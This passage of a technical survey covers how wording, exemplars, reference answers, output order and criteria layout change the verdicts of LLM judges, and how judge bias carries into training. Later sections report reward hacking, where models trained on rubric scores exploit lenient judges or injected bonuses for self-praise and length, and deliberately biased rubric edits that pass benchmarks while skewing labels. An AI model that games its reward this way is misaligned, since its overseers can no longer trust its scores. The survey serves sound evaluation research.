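Vaugrante and Hagendorff chose exemplars on which human raters largely agreed and whose average ratings were close to one of the described levels. This keeps disputed verdicts out of the prompt, but it also leaves borderline cases without an example. In one part of their study, judges marked answers to 600 difficult questions as correct or incorrect. Prompts with exemplars and detailed instructions left accuracy almost unchanged, but the share of errors that were false acceptances fell by 28.9 percentage points. At the average accuracy of 96.5%, a judge makes about 21 errors on 600 answers, so the drop amounts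 to roughly six verdicts. Either the exemplars or the longer instructions could have caused it.

### Reference answers with a score attached

A reference answer responds to the same question as the answer being judged, so it can supply facts that the judge lacks. Some prompts also state what score the reference would earn. Li, Dou and colleagues tested this by adding a reference marked 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 to a prompt that had none. The two benchmarks came with full-mark references. For the lower scores, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns writing an answer to fit each score's description and checking that it did.

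Reference answers marked 1 to 4 shifted scores towards their own mark, especially with DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges. For example, these judges gave more 2s when the prompt showed an answer worth 2. A full-mark reference did not shift scores towards full marks, and it produced the best or nearly the best match with human scores. However, it still changed 35% to 49% of the scores, more than relabelling or reordering the levels usually did.

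A change that large can be an improvement if enough of the old scores were wrong. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 45 of 100 answers, and adding a reference changes 45 of its scores. If 25 changes correct a wrong score, 10 make a correct score wrong and 10 replace one wrong score with another, the judge now agrees with people on 60 answers. In the household example, the reference should lower the score of an answer that gives the wrong time limit for thawed chicken. Because a reference adds information, only a comparison with human labels can show whether the new scores are better.

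Yamauchi and colleagues measured the benefit of a full-mark reference answer by removing it from the judge prompt. The correlation with human scores fell by 0.03 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for Llama 3.1 70B. When the prompt also lacked its specific criteria, removing the reference lowered the correlation by 0.10 for GPT-4o and 0.21 for Llama. A good rubric therefore seems to provide much of what a reference contributes.

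The prompt also needs to explain how the judge should use the reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports only modest gains from adding a reference with little guidance on how to use it, and proposes telling the judge to prefer the answer closer to the reference in quality and content. One of its prompts instead tells the judge to pick whichever answer is more similar to the reference. This is risky for open-ended questions, where a good answer may look nothing like the reference.

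A mistake in a reference answer can cause a judge to give wrong verdicts. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested four judges that check the values an AI agent passes to a software tool. Replacing one correct value in the reference with a wrong one, and changing nothing else, lowered the judges' acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 percentage points and raised their acceptance of wrong values by 20 to 58 points. These figures come from two benchmarks in which real models had made the errors.

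On factual questions, judges sometimes do the opposite. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that they tended to disregard a swapped reference that contradicted what they had learned in training. When the swapped reference agreed with what the judge had learned, accuracy was nearly the same as with the original. The results are probably compatible, because a judge can't have learned in training a value that appears only in one agent's conversation. A team should be most careful with references that state something surprising or recently changed, since the judge may grade by what it learned in training instead.

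### Earlier scores left in the context

When a system sends a rejected answer back for revision, the next judge prompt may still contain the previous score, even though nobody meant it as guidance. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, using 192,000 calls to eight models. The models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. The judge received no history, a note that the text was a revision, or the full history, which added an attempt number and a previous score to that note. The researchers picked the previous score at random below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text. The table compares the full history with no history.

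| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Scores fell for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. Its change could be due to chance, and so could the two increases in acceptance. The acceptance-heavy exemplars had shifted the same model by 20 to 30 points, so resistance to one kind of stray score doesn't imply resistance to another.

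The value of the previous score sometimes made little difference. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 with no history to 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full history, whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, however, each extra point in the previous score raised the new score by about 0.27. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test an irrelevant number in the same place, so they can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number. They also never tested a previous score above the pass mark, and such a score might raise verdicts.

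They then gave GPT-4.1 real messages from a compliance system, with human labels in three categories. Of 222 messages that an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% correctly with no history, but only 11.3% when it received the classifier's wrong label. When they supplied a wrong label for 219 messages that the classifier had got right, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these correctly without a history, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.2%).

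A warning to disregard the history removed the average loss of accuracy on those 219 messages. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested the warning with numerical scores on only one summary. It didn't help there, and asking for criterion-by-criterion reasoning increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Leaving old scores out of the prompt is simpler and safer than adding a warning.

### Assembling a set

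For an accept-or-reject judge, equal numbers of accepted and rejected exemplars are a reasonable start. People who write prompts tend to pick good answers as illustrations, so most of the labels may be acceptances unless someone checks. The right split is less clear when real answers pass far more or less than half the time. People accepted 56.5% and 63.5% of the answers that Ahmad and colleagues checked, so their results can't show whether an equal split works because it is equal or because it is close to the true rate. In one of the collections that Agichtein and colleagues used, only 3.5% of documents were relevant, and conventional classifiers trained on similar numbers of examples per grade marked far too many as relevant. A judge with written criteria may be less prone to this error, but its acceptance rate still needs checking against human labels.

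On a scale with more levels, the set should include at least one exemplar for each. The household prompt therefore needs three, and the egg example covers only the score of 2. If the prompt has room for more, the most useful additions are probably answers just above and just below the pass mark. The author should check each exemplar for rules it might imply by accident, and vary their order during testing in case the last label has an outsized effect.

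One set of exemplars can't show how much the choice of exemplars matters. Ahmad and colleagues recommend testing at least four draws and comparing them with a prompt that has no exemplars. The draws should have the same label balance and coverage, and exclude answers from the test set. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) does this inexpensively, with two articles at each of four quality levels and usually a new combination for each of five repeats. Averaging the verdicts reduces the influence of any one set, but the tester should first compare the sets' acceptance rates. If changing the exemplars moves the rate by six points, a three-point difference between two rubric wordings, each tested with a single set, is too small to interpret.

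## Ordering the prompt: rubric, answer, reasoning and score

The household prompt asks the judge to explain its judgement in two sentences and then write the score. Someone might reverse the two so that a program can read the score from the first line. The criteria and anchors would stay the same, but the judge would compute the score from different text, because each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes depends on everything before it. If x is the prompt with the answer to be judged, r the explanation and s the score, the two formats generate them with these probabilities:

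reasons first: P(r | x) × P(s | x, r)

score first: P(s | x) × P(r | x, s)

When a model gives its reasons first, noting the wrong time limit for thawed chicken makes a low score more likely. If it gives the score first, it can only justify that score afterwards or, occasionally, contradict it. If the model's probabilities were perfectly coherent, a given explanation and score would be equally likely together in either order, and the order wouldn't matter on average. Training doesn't guarantee this coherence, so the effect has to be measured.

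### Reasons before or after the score

In an early test, *LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) had four GPT models rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues with known problems, such as repetition. The scale ran from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). One GPT-4 version averaged 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it wrote the score first. It averaged 3.13 when it gave no reasons, close to the score-first average, as one would expect if reasons written after the score had no influence on it.

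However, the request for an explanation is part of the prompt, so it can affect the score even if the explanation comes later. With one GPT-3.5 version, asking for reasons after the score raised the average from 4.51 to 5.49, and asking for them before the score raised it to 7.66. With a later GPT-4 version, the order hardly mattered (7.54 with reasons first, 7.69 with the score first). Reasons-first judging was usually harsher, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare the scores with human ratings, so their results don't show whether it was more accurate. All four models have long been superseded.

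Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested the order again with yes-or-no verdicts. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether medical and scientific answers met individual criteria. They returned each verdict in a structured record with separate fields for the explanation and the verdict. In one version the explanation came first, in another the verdict came first, and in a third the explanation field stayed empty. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models.

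Putting the verdict first made the judges more lenient. They gave credit more often, both where it was correct according to the reference labels and where it wasn't. The effect on accuracy was less consistent, but the verdict-first format was the most accurate of the three in five of eight settings. A judge can become more lenient without becoming less accurate because extra correct acceptances can offset extra wrong ones. In a real prompt, swapping two field names could be enough to cause such a shift.

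Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts to train small models, which GPT-OSS-120B then graded on four test sets. When the 3B judge gave its verdict before its explanation, the trained model scored higher than with the reverse order in all eight comparisons, by an average of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the average difference was close to zero. The researchers suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken explanation and then follow it. GPT-OSS-120B was also one of the three models used to produce the reference labels, so neither result is independent of its preferences.

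There is also a little evidence from human labels. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that its judge, OLMo2-32B, agreed more closely with people when it gave the score before the explanation. The study needed only the scores, so this order also let it cut the output from about 150 tokens per judgement to 10.

A convincing explanation is weak evidence for a verdict, whether the judge writes it before or after the verdict. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve judges compare pairs of answers in seven languages and explain each verdict before giving it. People then read a sample of the explanations without seeing the answers. In the cases where the judge disagreed with the human label, they correctly inferred the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the human label only 2% of the time. The explanations were coherent but supported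 the wrong conclusion, so how well a judge's reasons read is a poor basis for approving an edit.

Examples in a judge prompt should follow the same order as the output format. The household prompt's egg example gives the score before the reason, but its output format puts the reason first, so the judge might follow either order.

### How reasoning narrows the scores

Another way to compare formats is to look at the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score. A judge might give an answer an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4. A program that takes the most likely score records 8, while one that takes the average records 7.6. If a second answer has probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 for the same scores, the two answers tie at 8 on the most likely score, but the first is ahead on the average, 7.6 to 7.55.

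*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines how written reasoning affects these probabilities. GPT-4o and three smaller models scored answers from 1 to 9, with or without writing a brief explanation first. When GPT-4o scored answers individually on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one is known to be better, the standard deviation of its probabilities was about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it. The table shows how often the better answer got the higher score, with ties counting as half.

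| Judge and scoring rule | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most likely score | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o, average score | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, most likely score | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average score | 72.7% | 79.3% |

The narrowing follows partly from how a judge commits to one line of reasoning. By the law of total variance, the variance of a score S over all the explanations R that a judge might write is

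Var(S) = E[Var(S | R)] + Var(E[S | R])

The first term is the uncertainty left in the score after an explanation, and the second is how much the score varies between explanations. Wang and colleagues generated only one explanation per judgement, always taking the most likely next word, so their probabilities did not include the second term. An answer that would get a 6 after one explanation and an 8 after another could look like an 8 with little uncertainty.

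In the tests where judges gave scores and the program averaged them, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. Reasoning usually helped when the judge had to name the better of two answers directly. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus 2 7B, a small model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one benchmark. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports that removing the explanation generally hurt judges on an easier set of questions. On a harder set, the results varied widely, and a few of the strongest models stayed level or improved slightly.

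Removing the reasoning from a judge prompt therefore changes more than its format, and the effect depends on whether the system uses the average or the most likely score. These comparisons, like rank correlations, don't measure how lenient the judge is.

### Reasoning that stays hidden

Most of these experiments concern an explanation that the judge writes in its reply. Many current models also work through the problem first in *hidden reasoning*, text that the reply doesn't include. If such a model writes "Score: 2" on its first line, the score still follows some reasoning, so the requested order of score and explanation may matter less.

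There is little direct evidence for this. A clean test would swap the output order with hidden reasoning on and then with it off, and none of the studies here did both. GPT-OSS-20B can reason before it replies, and the output order had almost no effect on the models trained on its verdicts. But GPT-OSS-20B is also much larger than the 3B judge, and Zhang and colleagues disabled thinking in at least part of their study, so hidden reasoning may not be the cause.

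Two other results concern the amount of reasoning. Vaugrante and Hagendorff ran ten reasoning models at low and medium effort and found that the setting changed neither accuracy nor leniency when the judges marked answers as correct or incorrect. Those judges were given the correct answer and rarely made mistakes, so more reasoning could not have helped much. *ProfBench* (2025) used a short prompt that asked only for yes or no, on the grounds that reasoning models can think without being told to. More elaborate prompts, including ones that set out a reasoning process, used many more tokens and brought no gain.

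Asking a reasoning model to explain before it scores may add little to a verdict it has already worked out. The visible explanation can still help a person review the verdict, though it may leave out what decided the score.

### The order of the criteria

When a judge scores several qualities in one reply, its earlier scores may influence the later ones. For example, a summary that has just received a 2 for coherence might get a lower score for fluency than if fluency had been scored first. This effect differs from that of the order of the score levels within one criterion.

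Xu and colleagues tested it with the same six open models they used for score levels. The judges rated 96 stories on six criteria and 400 summaries on four, without writing explanations. The researchers balanced the positions with the same kind of rotation as before, using 12 orders for the stories and 8 for the summaries.

For each judge and criterion, they then tested whether the criterion's position affected its score. It did in 58 of 60 cases, where chance alone would produce about three. On a scale from 1 to 5, the gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on summaries. Comparing only the highest and lowest positions exaggerates the effect somewhat, because random variation alone would produce a gap between them. Still, a team that tracks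 the average fluency of its summaries could record a drop of a few tenths of a point because someone reordered the criteria.

Averaging over balanced orders often had only a small effect on agreement with human scores. For Qwen3.5-27B on summaries, the correlation was 0.451, compared with 0.445 when the judge scored the same number of times with a fixed order. For GPT-OSS-20B on stories, it rose much more, from 0.201 to 0.290. The improvement was statistically significant in 6 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

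### One call or several

Sending each criterion in a separate call removes the order of criteria and stops one score from influencing the next, but it changes the prompt much more than reordering a list does. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured the effect of separate calls with three inexpensive current models on about 5,000 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven benchmarks with human labels. The models received the same criteria either one at a time or as a whole rubric, and wrote an explanation with each verdict. The researchers also repeated the whole-rubric calls for about a tenth of the texts to measure noise.

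| Judge | Verdicts that differ between the two modes | Verdicts that differ on a repeat | Difference beyond noise, in points | Change in accuracy with the whole rubric, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 9.5 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 3.5 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 10.3 | +0.3 |

The choice of mode changed up to a tenth of the verdicts beyond noise, while overall accuracy moved by at most 1.5 points. The difference beyond noise is calculated only from the repeated texts, so it isn't exactly the gap between the first two columns. The two main runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could explain part of the change.

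The totals were stable, but results shifted more on particular kinds of text and criteria. Luna scored essays by language learners an average of 1.28 levels below the human raters when it judged one criterion at a time, and 1.05 below when it read the whole rubric. With the whole rubric, its accuracy on those essays rose by 5.9 points overall but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. On long answers to everyday questions, its accuracy fell by 5.3 points. Without the essays, Luna's pooled accuracy would have fallen slightly instead of rising.

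Weaker judges seem to do worse with several criteria at once. Zhang and colleagues found that judging all criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It made the 3B judge more lenient throughout the rubric, especially near the beginning and middle, while GPT-OSS-20B changed far less. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges that can also assess images, reports a clear drop for GPT-4o when it judged all criteria together. Joint judging also generally made judges less sensitive to trade-offs, where one answer is better on one criterion and the other answer on another. Such trade-offs make up only about 10% of the comparisons in *PRIMEAPE*, so a judge's poor handling of them can easily go unnoticed in an overall figure.

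*PRIMEAPE* also shows that separate calls can be worse. Mikhailov and colleagues had models judge five criteria jointly and separately, with and without an explanation before the verdict. They measured agreement with human labels by macro-F1, which gives "A", "B" and "tie" equal weight however common each is. Without explanations, separating the criteria lowered the average by only 0.2 points out of 100. With explanations, it lowered the average by 3.0 points, and all twelve judges did worse.

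Asking for explanations raised agreement by 1.4 points in joint calls and lowered it by 1.5 points in separate ones. The gain in joint calls comes from three small judges that often failed to return a readable verdict. Their agreement rose by 7.0 points on average, and they returned readable verdicts more often when asked for explanations. The other nine judges must therefore have lost about half a point on average.

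The losses in separate calls may be related to ties. In those calls, adding explanations lowered agreement on truthfulness, safety and relevance, the three criteria on which people called the most ties, and barely changed it on naturalness and overall quality. A judge that has to write a paragraph about truthfulness may find a small difference and name a winner where people called a tie. The study doesn't test this explanation, and it ran each prompt only once, so part of any single judge's change could be noise.

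Rao and Callison-Burch sent 4.9 times as many requests when they separated the criteria, but Luna and Gemini cost only about 1.8 times as much, largely because a judge has to write an explanation for each criterion whether the criteria are separated or combined. A team can reasonably choose either method, but it shouldn't switch partway through a series of measurements, or during training, without comparing the labels the two methods produce.

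### Placing the rubric

Published prompts put the rubric either before or after the answer. *ProfBench* shows the judge the answer and then the criterion. Xu and colleagues put the rubric after the answer when the judge scored one criterion and before it when the judge scored several, but they didn't compare the two positions.

The position of the rubric should make some difference, because in the usual language model design the internal representation of each token depends only on the text before it. If the rubric comes first, the model can process the answer in light of the criteria, but if it comes last, the model has to process the answer without them and refer back to the answer when it reaches the verdict. On the other hand, a rubric at the end is closer to the verdict, which could help when the answer is very long. None of the experiments described here moves the rubric while keeping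 everything else fixed.

A rubric can go in the *system message*, where developers put standing instructions, or in the *user message*, which carries the individual request. Models learn to treat the two differently, so moving the rubric might change how strictly a judge applies it, but none of these studies isolates that effect either.

Teams may make both changes for reasons unrelated to judging. Many providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text. Teams can reuse the rubric across answers by putting it first, or put the answer first and reuse it when they judge each criterion in a separate call. An engineer could therefore move the rubric to save money without changing its wording. Until someone measures the effect, the team should test a new layout with the same four runs as a rewording.

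## Validating an edit: how agreement with people can hold while labels shift

After editing a judge prompt, a team will usually run the new version on answers that people have already labelled, and adopt it if agreement with those labels hasn't fallen. This check can miss large changes in the verdicts. Two versions of a prompt that each match people on 73% of yes-or-no items can give different verdicts on more than half of those items.

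### How far two judges with equal agreement can differ

If two judges give different yes-or-no verdicts on an item, one of them matches the human label and the other is in error. The items on which they differ therefore can't outnumber their errors combined. If a₁ and a₂ are the two agreement rates and d is the share of items on which the judges differ, then

d ≤ (1 − a₁) + (1 − a₂)

If two judges each agree with the human labels on 73% of items, they can disagree with each other on at most 0.27 + 0.27, or 54%, of items. They reach this limit if they never make an error on the same item. The same limit applies to scales with more levels, because two different scores can't both match the human one. If each judge agrees with the human labels on 95% of items, the limit drops to 10%.

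The differences can also all go in one direction. Let FA be the share of all items that a judge wrongly accepts and FR the share that it wrongly rejects. Then

agreement = 1 − (FA + FR)

judge's acceptance rate = people's acceptance rate + (FA − FR)

Agreement depends only on the total number of errors, while the acceptance rate also depends on how many are wrong acceptances and how many are wrong rejections. If people accept half the items, a judge with 73% agreement could accept anywhere from 23% to 77% of them. At 95% agreement the range is 45% to 55%, so high agreement limits how far an edit can shift the acceptance rate, but the shift could still be ten points.

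For a less extreme and more plausible case, suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers, and people prefer the shorter answer in 500 of them. An editor adds to the prompt a sentence about avoiding padding. The judge then switches 120 verdicts from the longer answer to the shorter one, which turns 60 right verdicts wrong and 60 wrong ones right.

| | People prefer the shorter | People prefer the longer |
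|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, judge picks the shorter | 340 | 110 |
| Old prompt, judge picks the longer | 160 | 390 |
| New prompt, judge picks the shorter | 400 | 170 |
| New prompt, judge picks the longer | 100 | 330 |

The judge agrees with people on 730 pairs under both prompts, but the share in which it prefers the shorter answer rises from 45% to 57%. Kappa also stays the same. Because people prefer each kind of answer half the time, chance agreement is 50% however often the judge picks the shorter one, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46 for both prompts. The team can detect the shift by splitting the error rate according to which answer people prefer. The judge's error rate rises from 22% to 34% where people prefer the longer answer and falls from 32% to 20% where they prefer the shorter one.

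An exact balance of 60 and 60 may look contrived, but there is a reason to expect something close to it. A small push towards brevity mostly changes verdicts that were already close, and people may find many of the same pairs close. If a share h of people would choose the shorter answer in such a pair, switching the verdict to the shorter answer changes the expected agreement on it by

h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1

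The loss of matches is zero when people divide evenly. If h is 0.45 for all 120 pairs, the judge loses about 12 matches and agreement falls from 73.0% to 71.8%, which a team could easily attribute to sampling error. If the judge's close calls are not close for people, the argument fails and agreement would fall noticeably.

Real verdicts can behave this way too. When Ahmad and colleagues tested exemplars that were mostly acceptances, the acceptance rate rose far above the human rate, but agreement with people stayed between the figures for two balanced sets of exemplars. Leniency is especially easy to miss when bad outputs are rare. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 judges on valid and invalid outputs. All 14 recognised about 58% of the valid ones, but every judge missed the same 26% of the invalid ones. In a test set with only 5% invalid outputs, a judge that missed all of them would lose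 just five percentage points of agreement.

### What rank correlation leaves out

Teams that use scores often check rank correlation instead. Spearman's formula for n answers without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / (n(n² − 1))

where D is the difference between an answer's two ranks. The scores themselves don't appear in it, which is why adding a point to every score leaves it unchanged. The rise can still affect which answers pass. If a judge scores five answers 3, 4, 6, 5 and 7 out of 10 and the pass mark is 6, two of them pass before such an edit and three after it.

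On a real scale, scores already at the maximum can't rise, so a general increase creates ties and may change the correlation slightly. The correlation could go up or down, and neither change would show that the judge had become more generous.

The experiment by Li, Dou and colleagues on the order of score levels shows that a judge's correlation with human scores can hold even when many of its own scores change. When they listed the levels in descending order, GPT-4o changed 23.6% of its scores on BiGGen Bench, yet its rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.567 to 0.584. The correlation also rose for the other four judges, including Qwen3-8B, which changed 46.2% of its scores while its correlation rose from 0.509 to 0.522. On FLASK, their other dataset with human scores, the correlation rose slightly for three judges and fell slightly for two.

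Many of these changes cancelled out, so the labels did not all shift in one direction. The result is still evidence that a correlation can stay stable while thousands of labels in a large dataset change.

*AudioJudge* (2025) reports that all its judges, which compared spoken answers, significantly favoured the longer answer in pairs that people had rated equal. The judges' rankings of the systems still correlated with the human rankings at above 0.9. The tied pairs made up only about 20% of the data, and the preference for length didn't favour any particular system. This preference was nearly harmless for a leaderboard, but the same verdicts would still have rewarded length in those pairs if used as training labels.

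### Rubric edits that passed a benchmark

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (also titled *When Rubrics Backfire*), tested whether agreement on one labelled dataset predicts agreement on another after a rubric is edited. The first dataset is the benchmark a team would use to approve the rubric. The second, the target, represents the material the judge will label afterwards, usually without human labels to check against. All judging is pairwise.

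Two of the conditions had no harmful aim. In the first, an automated process tuned the rubric to raise agreement on the benchmark and ignored the target. In the second, it generated new rubrics within fixed limits and received no feedback on how they performed. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, the judge for which the researchers produced the rubrics. Each cell gives agreement on the benchmark, then agreement on the target. The first two dataset pairs concern helpfulness and the other two harmlessness.

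| Dataset pair | Original rubric | Tuned on the benchmark | Rewritten at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real | 72.8% / 61.9% | 73.8% / 60.4% | 73.4% / 57.2% |
| Ultra-Creative | 72.8% / 59.1% | 73.8% / 58.2% | 73.4% / 56.2% |
| SafeRLHF-RMB | 68.6% / 82.6% | 72.2% / 85.0% | 69.7% / 80.2% |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 67.4% / 69.8% | 68.7% / 65.1% | 67.6% / 67.7% |

Every edit raised agreement on the benchmark, but all except one lowered it on the target. The exception, tuning on the SafeRLHF benchmark, raised target agreement by 2.4 points. The two largest losses on the target were 4.7 points each. One of them was on Anthropic-SafeRLHF, where a team looking only at the benchmark would have recorded a gain of 1.3 points.

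Ding and colleagues then gave the same rubrics to two other judges. The next table shows the change in target agreement, in percentage points.

| Judge and rubric | Ultra-Real | Ultra-Creative | SafeRLHF-RMB | Anthropic-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, tuned | +0.3 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, random | +0.5 | −2.1 | −5.0 | +2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, tuned | −3.1 | −2.0 | +8.1 | −3.8 |
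| DeepSeek-V3, random | −1.4 | −1.1 | +3.7 | −1.4 |

These results are more mixed. Seven of the sixteen cases show no loss, and DeepSeek-V3 gained 8.1 points on one target. Benchmark agreement fell in only two of the sixteen, by 2.3 and 0.2 points. Across all three judges, target agreement fell by an average of 0.5 points after tuning and 1.3 points after random rewriting. An ordinary edit that passes a benchmark therefore reduces target agreement only slightly on average, but it can reduce it by about five points in a particular case, and the benchmark result is a poor predictor of such losses.

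These tables also rest on few separate rubrics. In both conditions, each judge's benchmark agreement is identical for the two helpfulness pairs, so the researchers probably used one rubric for both. A fall in target agreement also doesn't by itself show a one-sided shift. Ding and colleagues call the drift directional because the judge moves away from the human labels, but for these two conditions they don't report whether its verdicts moved towards some feature, such as brevity or refusal.

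Edits designed to bias the judge lowered target agreement far more, by up to 9.5 points on helpfulness and 27.9 on harmlessness, while benchmark agreement stayed roughly the same.

### What a lean in the labels does to the trained model

Not every lean affects training. The reinforcement learning that Gunjal and colleagues used favours responses that score better than others in their group. A common version of this method calculates

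advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If a lenient judge adds 0.1 to every reward, the group mean also rises by 0.1 and the advantages don't change. A uniform rise is also harmless when training uses only which of two answers scored higher. It does matter when a team keeps every answer above a pass mark, or when the judge gives so many full marks that it no longer separates good answers from bad ones. Otherwise the danger comes from leniency that depends on some feature of the answer, such as its length, because the model can learn to produce more of that feature.

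Length is the best-documented case. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used judge labels to make a model's answers sound more like speech. Among pairs with an agreed verdict, the shorter answer was preferred 68% of the time. Training on 240 pairs cut the median answer from 237 characters to 75. Answers still got shorter, though by less, when the researchers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters, because colloquial answers also tended to be brief.

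The opposite lean, toward longer answers, is more familiar. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote about 200 characters more per answer than one trained on labels from a simple rule based on model size. The paper attributes the difference to the judge's bias toward long answers, which is likely, but it didn't test this separately.

People can share a judge's bias. In *BA-DPO* (2026), standard training on human preferences made answers 96 tokens longer with a small model and 68 tokens longer with a larger one. Some of that increase may be an improvement, because longer answers are sometimes better. A method designed for disagreement between groups of annotators had no effect on the length, since a bias that all annotators share doesn't make them disagree. When validating a judge prompt, a second judge with the same bias would likewise confirm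 the labels rather than expose the problem.

Leniency can affect the model in a different way. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a 7-billion-parameter model on rubric scores from GPT-4o-mini. Before training, they compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with the majority verdict of three much stronger models.

| Subject | Agreement | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
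|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |

By the earlier formula, the judge credited 3.5 points more criteria than the stronger models did in medicine and 15.4 points more in science. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected. Over training, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge typically erred by crediting a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one, or by treating something the answer only implied as stated.

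The medical model's HealthBench score also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which matched the stronger models on 92% of criteria, the share of bad new credits showed no upward trend and the HealthBench score kept improving. An agreement of 83% on the untrained model's answers was a poor guide to the judge's later labels because training moved the answers towards the judge's mistakes.

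*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with a different trained model. GPT-4o-mini's score for the model's medical answers kept climbing, to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined. A constant difference in strictness between the judges couldn't explain this, because it wouldn't make one score rise as the other fell.

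A better judge doesn't help if the bias comes from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the medical model with GPT-OSS-120B, then had three strong models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. The three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained model's answers had become longer and contained more incorrect claims. The researchers didn't change the rubric to test whether this weighting was the cause.

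Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested cause and effect in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to a reward. A model trained on instruction-following or health prompts received an extra 0.5 whenever its answer had a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, praise of itself or a set format. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset. It learned fastest, after as few as 68 steps, when the feature already tended to occur in good answers. By that reasoning, a model would probably learn to exploit a preference for length early, though the study didn't include one.

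All six models scored lower on the benchmark for their own subject than a model trained without the bonus, and four scored lower than before training. The model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1% on HealthBench, compared with 47.4% without the bonus. Some affected models hardly declined on a general chat benchmark that uses a judge, perhaps because that judge had the same biases. The bonus was also large compared with any change in score that a light rewording is likely to cause. In the two other combinations, the model never learned to produce the rewarded feature, probably because it was too rare in answers to those prompts.

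Ding and colleagues tested how rubric edits affect a trained model, but only for deliberately biased edits. On the target data, a separate judge preferred the model trained on the biased labels to one trained on the original labels in only about 41% of comparisons. When both training and testing used benchmark data, the figures were 43.1% for helpfulness and 33.7% for harmlessness, even though the labelling judge's agreement with people on that data had stayed roughly the same. There is little direct evidence on how an ordinary edit affects a trained model, apart from the small effects that Zhang and colleagues found when they moved the explanation after the verdict.

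### Whether a wider test set solves the problem

If a rubric fails on a second dataset, the obvious fix is to include that dataset in the test. Ding and colleagues tried this by requiring the edited rubrics to keep their agreement on an additional benchmark. The table shows by how many percentage points the deliberately biased edits still reduced target agreement.

| Dataset pair | One benchmark | Two benchmarks |
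|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Ultra-Creative | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| SafeRLHF-RMB | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 4.8 |

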